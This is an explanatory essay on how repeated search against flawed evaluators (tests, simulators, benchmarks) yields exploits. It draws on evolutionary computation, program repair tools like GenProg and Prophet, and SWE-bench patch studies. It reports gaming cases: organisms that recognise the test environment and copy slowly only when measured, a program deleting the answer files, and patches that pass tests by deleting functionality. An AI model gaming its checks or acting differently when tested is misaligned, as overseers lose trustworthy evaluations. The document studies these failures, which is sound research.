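# Search Against Imperfect Evaluators: Does the Evaluator Limit What a Model Can Reach?

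## How repeated search lifts a model above its single attempts

A large language model chooses each piece of its output with some randomness, so the same request can produce a different answer every time. On a hard problem, most of those answers may be wrong and a few right. If a computer program can identify the right ones, the model doesn't have to be reliable, because one can give it the same problem thousands of times and keep the answers that pass the check. Researchers have used this method to fix software bugs, solve programming-contest problems and find new mathematical objects. Evolutionary computation, which long predates language models, used a similar method, with random changes to programs in place of a model's suggestions.

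The generator proposes candidates and can be a language model or just random mutation. The evaluator is the program, test suite, simulator or judge that scores candidates or accepts and rejects them. A search loop runs the two together many times and selects the candidates that score well.

The simplest search loop is best-of-N, which draws N candidates independently, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the evaluator only accepts or rejects, one can use resampling, which draws candidates until the evaluator accepts one. Evolutionary search keeps high-scoring candidates and modifies them to produce new ones, over many rounds.

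Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is truly correct. Amplified competence is the rate of truly correct or useful output from the whole loop, compared with a single attempt by the model. Coverage can be high while amplified competence is low, because the evaluator also has to select a correct candidate.

### The ideal case

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So

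coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that is right 1% of the time has coverage of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, after 500 attempts. With a perfect evaluator, which accepts every correct candidate and no wrong one, the loop returns a correct answer whenever the candidates include one, so it fails less than 1% of the time. Resampling until the evaluator accepts a candidate takes 100 attempts on average (1/p, where p is the model's success rate on a single attempt).

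| Chance of success per attempt | Coverage, 100 attempts | Coverage, 500 attempts | Coverage, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63.2% |

As a rule of thumb, 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts. A model with p = 0 gets nothing from any number of them.

### Coverage in practice

Much of the hope that repeated sampling would work for language models came from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of programming-contest tasks, with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9%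 with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Repeated sampling could also cost less than using a stronger model once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with the stronger GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

In the coding figures, a problem counted as solved when a candidate passed the benchmark's tests, so the figures equal true coverage only as far as the tests are right. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, although excluding those problems changed the results little.

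Math word problems posed a different difficulty, since a user who doesn't already know the answer has no program to check it with. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers then selected answers as a user would have to, by taking the most common one or using scores from a reward model (a second model that rates answers). Over the same range of samples, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% correct final answers.

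Coverage over a whole benchmark also grows more slowly than the formula for one problem might suggest. Suppose a model solves one problem 2% of the time and another never. Its average success rate is 1%, as in the example above, but after 500 attempts average coverage is 50% and stays there. On each single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts N, as the formula predicts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reported data on 128 MATH problems consistent with this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The average failure rate over a benchmark can still follow a power law, shrinking in proportion to N^(−b). They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. A small b means that the model almost never solves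 many of the problems. With b = 0.5, for example, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

On very hard problems, additional attempts may eventually stop helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are too specific to guess. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Doubling from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while doubling from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI then ran the model 100 more times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

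That doesn't show that p was zero, but it does show how quickly the number of attempts needed to solve another problem can rise. As Epoch AI points out, if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. A newer model can change p itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that 38% of Tier 4 problems were solved at least once in ten runs, including one that no model had solved before.

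All of this assumes independent attempts, but a model can also try again with its earlier attempts in view. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 999 submissions within one long run. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct (or, on a medical benchmark, its partial score). In the other, it learned only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission helped on all five main benchmarks. Feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark. The feedback condition is close to resampling with a perfect evaluator, except that a language model judged correctness on Humanity's Last Exam.

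### One round of FunSearch

Best-of-N draws each candidate from scratch, so it makes no use of near misses. Evolutionary search gives near misses back to the generator as starting points for new candidates. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, did this with a language model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, among others. The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from an n-dimensional grid, with three possible values per coordinate, so that no three of them lie on a line.

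The user supplies an "evaluate" function that scores solutions, and usually a program skeleton as well. For the cap set problem, the score is the size of the set, and the skeleton is a greedy algorithm that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from a trivial one that returns a constant.

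1. The system chooses parents. Its database holds programs in several separate populations ("islands"). It picks an island at random and takes two programs from it, with a preference for high scores and short code.
2. It builds a prompt. The lower-scoring parent goes first under the name "priority_v0", the better one follows as "priority_v1", and the prompt ends with the bare header of a function "priority_v2".
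3. The language model fills in the missing function. Having just read a worse version and a better one, it tends to continue the series.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the result. Programs that exceed the time or memory limit, or that produce an invalid output, go no further.
5. The system stores each valid program with its score on the island its parents came from, where it can become a parent in turn.

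Every four hours the system also empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on a line of programs that has stopped improving.

Each step in FunSearch is simple, but the paper's results took on the order of a million samples from a fast, fairly modest model, typically with 15 processes drawing samples and 150 scoring them. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found it, so even the full search loop succeeds only some of the time, and the researchers raised their chances by repeating it.

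The supplementary material to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports a test of whether evolution does anything that a million independent draws would not. The test used admissible sets, which are objects for building large cap sets out of small ones. The full system found the complete set of 3,003 vectors in two of five runs. When the researchers drew every program from the initial prompt, with no feedback from earlier results, none of five runs found it. That difference alone is thin evidence, but the average score was also lower without evolution. The language model mattered too. When hand-designed random mutations replaced it, every run fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The supplement estimates that one such experiment with an open model costs $800 to $1,400.

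### AlphaEvolve and its search mode

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is FunSearch's successor, and its rounds follow the same order. The system samples a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code, their scores and any background the user has supplied. The model responds with a list of edits, each giving a passage of the parent to find and the text to replace it with. The system applies the edits, runs the user's "evaluate" function on the new program and stores the program with its scores.

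FunSearch evolved one Python function of perhaps 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, in any language, and needs only thousands of samples. With so few samples, it can use something like 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. Users can reduce that time by ordering tests from easiest to hardest, so that weak programs fail early.

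Novikov and colleagues also repeated the check on whether evolution helps, this time by giving the model the same initial program at every step. Results got worse on both problems they tried. With the full system, they found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, known since 1969, needed 49. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses in chip design, DNA sequencing and power grid control.

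*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "search mode", used for many mathematical problems, in which the system evolves programs that search for a solution instead of evolving the solution itself or a program that writes it down. Each program starts with the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is the score of the best object it finds. Search mode can try vastly more candidates than a language model can propose, because a call to the model is slow and expensive, while adding an edge to a graph and rescoring it takes very little computation.

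One model call can in this way start a search through millions of candidates. A run with 1,000 model calls, each starting a search through a million objects, would score a billion objects, nearly all of which would never appear in a prompt. Selection happens at two levels, with each search procedure keeping the best objects it finds and the outer loop keeping the procedures whose best objects score highest. Search pressure, meaning how strongly selection favours high scores, depends on the number of candidates, the number of rounds and how selective each round is. Search mode raises this pressure far beyond what the number of model calls would suggest.

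Repeated search favours whatever raises the number that the "evaluate" function returns. For cap sets, a computer can check exactly whether three points lie on a line, and the size of the set is what the mathematician wants to know. Often, though, the score is a stand-in. A test suite stands in for a correct program, a simulator for a data centre, and a finite list of sample points for an inequality that has to hold everywhere. Georgiev and colleagues saw some runs exploit loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. The loop optimises the score and has no separate access to what its user meant, so a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator enters the database like any other, and in evolutionary search it becomes a parent.

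## Kinds of evaluator flaw, with cases from evolutionary computation

An exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator but does not do the intended task. A candidate that does the task is not an exploit, even if it looks odd, and neither is one that fails the task but scores well for another reason, such as luck. One can test whether a flaw is responsible by repairing it and scoring the candidate again, since an exploit's score will then drop sharply.

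Evolutionary computation is useful for studying exploits because its generators only make random changes and sometimes combine parts of two parents. They have no model of the task or the evaluator, so the exploits they produce can't result from an intent to cheat. Most of the famous cases appear in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who ran the experiments themselves.

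### Telling exploits from other surprises

Some of these surprises were valid solutions that only looked like cheating. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program has to forward the right one of several input signals. The search returned solutions with fewer rules than seemed necessary. The experimenters expected to find a scoring error, so they ran one such solution on every possible input, and it got all of them right. It needed fewer rules because it also relied on the order in which the platform evaluated them.

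Another case is less clear-cut. Digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and had no way to sense where it ended. Nobody expected an organism to do better than overshoot the end by one step, which would lower its score slightly. In one run, however, an organism scored perfectly by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, and it was one on that trail, but the same count would presumably have failed on a trail of a different length.

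A candidate overfits when it does the task on the cases the evaluator tests but fails on others. This differs from a plain exploit, where the evaluator is wrong about the cases it has tested. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft on a runway. The evaluator simulated 25 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. Feldt then tested the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 held-out combinations. The programs failed on 1,299 on average, and even the best failed on 392. Not all of these failures are due to overfitting, because the score was a total of penalties and a program could score best while still failing some of its 25 cases. But even if the simulator scores all 25 landings correctly, success on them is weak evidence about 10,000 others.

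Overfitting is hard to distinguish from an exploit when all the test cases share a pattern. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get everything right by reversing its last response. The networks had overfitted to one order of presentation if the task was to eat only the food, but they were exploits if the task was to learn, which is what the researchers wanted to study. Randomising the order solved the problem.

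A good score can also come from noise. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search for a circuit that tells a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, with every candidate measured on a real chip. The best of the 50 initial random circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. Measuring such a circuit again is enough to show that its score was due to chance.

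The same experiment contained a flaw that no amount of repetition would have removed. An integrator added up each circuit's output voltage over ten test tones, five at each frequency, and the score was

score = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|.

With k₁ and k₂ both equal to 1, a circuit that connected its output to its input scored above zero, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson had to choose constants that gave them a score of zero, and the two constants differ by less than 1%.

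### A disputed case

A team led by Ecarlat used evolutionary search to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found movements that struck the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and stuck between them. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions.

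Lehman and colleagues put this story among the exploited bugs and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent. But the evaluator doesn't seem to have made a mistake. It had to register where the box ended up, and the box did end up there. For an engineer who needs a robot to keep working with a jammed gripper, the arm's movements are an excellent solution. If the experimenters wanted to know what the arm could do without grasping, the same movements are exploits, because the set-up failed to enforce a rule against grasping.

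So the definition can't be applied until someone has specified the task, including which means are off limits. The purpose of the task often makes this clear. Cully and colleagues wanted gaits that a six-legged robot could switch to after damage, so they searched for the fastest gait at every level of foot contact, including none. They thought walking without foot contact was impossible, but the search found a gait that a robot with broken feet could use, in which it flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

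### A measure that stands in badly for the goal

Karl Sims's virtual creatures, published in 1994, were bodies of connected blocks with small neural networks driving the joints. To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further.

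Speed over ten seconds was a poor measure of walking. The exploit doesn't need any error in the physics or the arithmetic, since the creatures really did move at the recorded speed. Roughly, a rigid pole of height h that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by h/2, an average of h/20 per second over the ten seconds. A creature therefore needs no muscles to score, and every mutation that adds height raises its score.

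Sims changed the evaluator so that each creature had time to collapse before the measurement began. This closed the loophole, and the same kind of random variation then produced creatures that walked.

Fixing an evaluator can also open a new loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced motionless towers. To fix this, Krcah instead measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. Each was a long pole with a heavy "head" that kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. The scores alone suggested a large improvement in jumping, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creatures.

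Other measures fail because they leave out something experts take for granted. One search for lens systems met the formal specification and beat two designs from an earlier optimisation study by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Errors in the simulator

The best-documented case of a faulty simulator comes from Feldt's work on aircraft brakes. He evolved programs that set a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable. Each program had to stop the aircraft within 335 metres while keeping the forces on the cable, the aircraft's hook and the pilot within limits. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but near-perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could not find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

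According to *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002), the cause was that programs returned "not-a-number" at a crucial step. This special value represents an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator mishandled it and registered success even though no energy had gone into braking. In standard floating-point arithmetic, checking whether not-a-number is greater than a limit always returns false, which may be how these programs escaped the penalties for excessive force.

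In a later version by Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, the aircraft lands on a carrier, and the force grows so large that the stored number rolls over to zero. Feldt's earlier account is probably safer to rely on. In both versions, a calculation error led the simulator to reward the landing as gentle.

Feldt had called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure", since it judges every program. He repaired the fault, checked the simulator for others and started again. The 80 programs, which averaged 1,299 failures, came from the repaired version. The repair removed the false successes but didn't produce a perfect controller. Feldt thought it plausible that many of the remaining failures, those with light, fast aircraft, occurred because the programs didn't use the aircraft's mass properly, a weakness in the programs that repairing the simulator doesn't fix.

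In another case, candidates could change the accuracy of their own simulation. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the energy this added made the robot vibrate across the floor.

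### A test that candidates can tell from normal conditions

Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, cope with high mutation rates. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain computational tasks. Ofria wanted to rule out such improvements and study only how organisms became robust to mutation. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, the system deleted it.

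Copying rates should then have stopped rising, but after staying level for a while they started to climb. Ofria noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, while inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs. They therefore appeared slow in the test, went back to the population and copied themselves quickly there.

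Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment, so organisms could no longer recognise the test. This helped, but rates still rose because some organisms had begun to perform the tasks at random. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. In that case, a single measurement can't distinguish it from an organism that never performs the task, and it goes on to get the benefit half the time in the main environment.

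The evaluator had two weaknesses, and randomising the inputs fixed only one of them. Ofria eventually solved the problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment, removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

When candidates compete, their opponents are part of the evaluator, including any bugs those opponents have. In 1997, the students in a graduate artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most entries searched ahead through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network. Its output encoding used exponential functions, which let it choose squares extremely far away.

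Opening with a very distant move won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The tournament counted these forfeits the same as wins earned by lining up five marks.

As with the gripper, whether the search succeeded depends on the task. It worked for a student who only wanted to win the tournament, but it didn't produce a good player, since one opponent with better memory management would have exposed its weakness. A candidate can also interfere with the evaluator's materials, as one evolved program did when it deleted the files that held the correct answers.

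### A circuit that works on one chip

Thompson avoided simulator errors by testing every circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire. The search used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits described how its cells connected and what each one did. The circuits had no clock for timing the incoming waves, whose periods were about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a cell takes to react, and many people thought the task impossible. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, Thompson had a circuit with no visible errors.

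Thompson then tried to work out which cells the circuit used. Only about half had any connection through which they could affect the output. He held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that made no difference. Several cells with no route to the output were indispensable. They somehow influenced their neighbours other than through the normal wiring. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

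A designer's model of the chip, in which cells are logic gates and unconnected cells do nothing, would have ruled this circuit out. Thompson deliberately ran the search without such a model so that the circuit could use any physical behavior of the silicon. The high score was correct for that chip in that room, so Lehman and colleagues list the circuit among the valid solutions.

It becomes a failure if the goal is a design to manufacture, and even then it looks more like overfitting than like Feldt's false landings. The evaluator tested candidates on one chip in one set of conditions. Testing each candidate on several chips at several temperatures would be like adding test cases.

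### How random changes find exploits

These generators could not look for loopholes, but they produced exploits because the evaluator accepted them and because exploits are often easier to reach than real solutions.

In one of the collection's legitimate surprises, Watson and Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution requires a delicate balance between sensors and wheels, so only a tiny fraction of possible settings produce it. The search often found robots that spin their way to the light instead, a solution that is easier to reach because a very large range of settings produces it. Exploits can be easier to reach for the same reason. Suppose one random candidate in a million solves the task, one in 10,000 exploits a flaw, and the evaluator accepts both. Then the first accepted candidate is an exploit 99% of the time.

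An exploit can also be easier to reach through small changes, each of which raises the score a little. A slightly taller tower falls further and scores slightly better, while a half-formed leg may earn no score at all. Thompson found that evolution needed such gradual improvements. Earlier versions of his experiment, in which the evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed.

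Once an exploit exists, selection copies it. Feldt's brake programs show how fast this can go. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, gives the settings as 1,000 programs, 200 generations and tournaments of five. In a tournament, the system draws five programs at random and the best becomes a parent. Suppose a single program has an exploit that beats everything else, and its offspring inherit it intact. A parent lacks the exploit only if all five programs in its tournament lack it, so after n generations the expected share of exploits is roughly

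1 − 0.999^(5^n).

That is 0.5% after one generation, 12% after three and 96% after five. In reality, mutation and recombination break some copies, so the takeover is slower. Feldt reports that all programs in the population soon used the exploit.

In best-of-N, an exploit can rank first, but the other candidates can still be inspected. In evolutionary search, an exploit can also displace partial solutions that don't use it and that later generations would have built on. However, the exploit's spread through the population made Feldt's bug easy to diagnose, because tracing a simulation of any one program was enough to reveal it.

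### No rate from anecdotes

The collection can't show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a selected story became a co-author. Many of the 32 anecdotes describe legitimate solutions or parallels with biology rather than exploits. Calculating a rate would require a count of all the searches people ran, including those in which nothing strange happened, which no one has.

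The bias also runs in the other direction, because researchers usually publish the version of an experiment that finally worked, after fixing the bugs. Feldt quotes the evolutionary computation researcher Peter Bentley as saying that such bugs "are never reported in any publication". Exploits that nobody noticed are missing too. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common, and they may well be right, but they leave measuring its prevalence to future work and suggest a survey.

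Single cases are still enough to prove that each kind of flaw can mislead a search with no intelligence behind it. After a repair, Sims's creatures went on to walk. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. They patched the model, but the next results broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

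## Automated program repair: when passing the tests is not a fix

In automated program repair, a tool tries to fix bugs without a programmer. Researchers in the field published hundreds of patches (changes to a program's code) along with the tests they had passed, so others could later count how many were real fixes.

Most of these tools use an approach called generate-and-validate. The user supplies a buggy program and a test suite. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the passing tests cover behaviour that a fix has to preserve. The tool changes the program, runs the tests and repeats this until a version passes them all.

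GenProg, an evolutionary tool for C programs, changes only statements that run during a failing test. It can delete them or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program, but it can't write new code. It copies existing code because a programmer who made a mistake in one place may have written the same logic correctly in another. Each candidate's score is a weighted count of the tests it passes, and the search continues until a candidate passes every test or time runs out.

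### Passing tests without repairing anything

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

Lehman and colleagues, who include this story in their collection, also describe how the evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers was discovered. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, all from programs that were plainly still broken. Deleting the files had left the test function with nothing to compare, so it gave a perfect score to every program in the population, not only the one that deleted them. In another project, the evaluator limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none.

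### Re-examining the published patches

GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 passed the tests that all 414 had reportedly passed, and only five were correct.

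The other 304 patches were accepted because of faults in the scripts that ran the tests. For PHP, a programming language, the test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of the language. A patch could therefore break the script that was testing it, and a crash could count as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches really passed the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without an error code, not that the image was correct.

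Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, one test triggered the bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

To test how much the rest of GenProg contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a branch to go one way, or makes a function return early. Kali did at least as well as GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, even though it had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try per bug and the older tools seem to have had tens of thousands.

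| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a passing patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Weak tests don't fully explain these failures. Qi and colleagues repaired the test machinery, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found no patches.

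Better tests removed GenProg's false successes but led to no new correct patches, so its generator was also limiting what it could fix. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only three of those. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most of the bugs had a single failing test, so an almost correct patch scored no better than the original program.

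### Wrong patches for each correct one

We can tell whether the tests are limiting a search only if we know there was a correct patch to find. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, checked this for SPR and its successor Prophet. They used the same set of bugs but dropped 36 that were deliberate changes in functionality, which left 69. For 24 of these, at least one version of the search space contained a correct patch, usually just one.

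Long and Rinard then ran the tools for up to 12 hours per bug and recorded every patch that passed. With its standard settings, Prophet found 285 passing patches for the PHP bugs, of which 18 were correct. For the other programs it found 2,564, of which seven were correct. The false share (the share of accepted candidates that are wrong) was about 94% for PHP and 99.7% for the rest. They attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while none of the other programs has more than 773.

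Prophet normally returns the first patch that passes the tests, so a correct patch doesn't help if a wrong one passes before it. Long and Rinard also tried larger search spaces, in which the tool considers more places to change and more complicated changes. The results below compare Prophet's standard space with the largest one, which has more than ten times as many patch templates.

| Number of bugs | Standard space | Largest space |
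|---|---|---|
| Correct patch exists in the space | 19 | 24 |
| Prophet finds a correct patch within 12 hours | 18 | 10 |
| The first passing patch is correct | 15 | 6 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer, mostly because it ran out of time. Even a perfect evaluator, choosing among everything Prophet found in 12 hours, would have got only 10 correct repairs from the largest space. Prophet missed four of those 10 because the tests were weak, compared with three in the standard space. The weak tests probably did somewhat more harm than these counts show, since a wrong patch that passes has to go through the entire suite, while a stronger suite might have rejected it after one test.

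This seems to be the first measured case of an evaluator limiting a search. Feldt's landings and Sims's falling towers had shown that a search can select an exploit, but Long and Rinard could count the bugs for which the search had a correct answer and returned a wrong one because the evaluator did not distinguish between them.

A better generator can partly make up for a weak evaluator. SPR and Prophet run the same tests on the same candidate patches, but in a different order. SPR orders the patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a model trained on past human fixes. In the standard search space, the first passing patch was correct for 11 bugs with SPR and for 15 with Prophet.

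### Patches that overfit

Qi, Long and Rinard judged patches by analysing them individually. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, instead used a stricter, held-out test that was not used in the search. They collected 998 buggy programs that students had written for six small assignments in a programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and software generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution.

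When GenProg used the instructor's tests, its patches passed all of them by definition, but the median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. The more of the instructor's tests GenProg had, the better its patches did on the held-out suite. For programs that already passed most tests, repair was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. This time GenProg used the generated tests, and one of its patches returned the third number in nearly every case where the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median, so the patch passed all six. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the student's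 original program.

The tests were correct for every case they covered, so the patch had overfitted to them. The students' fixes also overfitted and failed many held-out tests, though the students could see only how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, not the tests themselves. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students and the tools.

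### Language models and weak benchmark tests

A language model can read a description of the bug and write new code, so a far larger share of its candidates are correct than of GenProg's. This lowers the share of accepted patches that are wrong, even if the tests are no better. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 10% of wrong ones. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct, about 99% of the accepted patches are wrong, but if half the candidates are correct, about 9% are.

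The evidence roughly fits this. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three language-model tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues screened by human reviewers. The benchmark checks each patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue themselves. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

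The researchers then used a language model to write tests that would give different results for a tool's patch and the developers' patch. These tests exposed differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Because a difference is not necessarily an error, the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that the tools' success rates were about six percentage points too high. Most of the 77 remained uncertain, so the true share of wrong patches could be a good deal higher.

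One of the wrong patches closely resembles GenProg's patches. SymPy, a mathematics library, was rejecting valid points because its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly flagged them in a certain mode. The tool disabled the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more errors by having a language model write subtly wrong patches that still passed the tests, then write new tests to reject them. The strengthened test suites rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

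On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 45.89% of the issues, Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests about as often as on an easier benchmark. A benchmark can therefore be much harder for models without being any better at catching wrong patches.

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that a stricter test can reject a valid fix because it differs from the developers' own. Yu and colleagues had found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and had revised or removed them before the main evaluation, but some could remain. The original benchmark's tests also reject valid fixes. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks on which models performed inconsistently, they found tests that required a particular implementation and others that checked for things not mentioned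 in the issue. The software that reads the test logs also causes errors, and correcting it alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

About 95% of GenProg's passing patches were wrong, compared with perhaps 10% to 20% for language-model agents on SWE-bench Verified. The bugs, the tests and the methods of judging all differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement is due to the models. Better tests seem unlikely to explain most of it, though, because researchers still easily find gaps in them.

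### When the model writes the tests

A benchmark applies its tests after the agent has finished. While working, the agent often has no test for the new issue and has to write its own, so the same model may produce both the patch and part of the evaluator. An error in the model's interpretation of the issue can then affect both the patch and the test.

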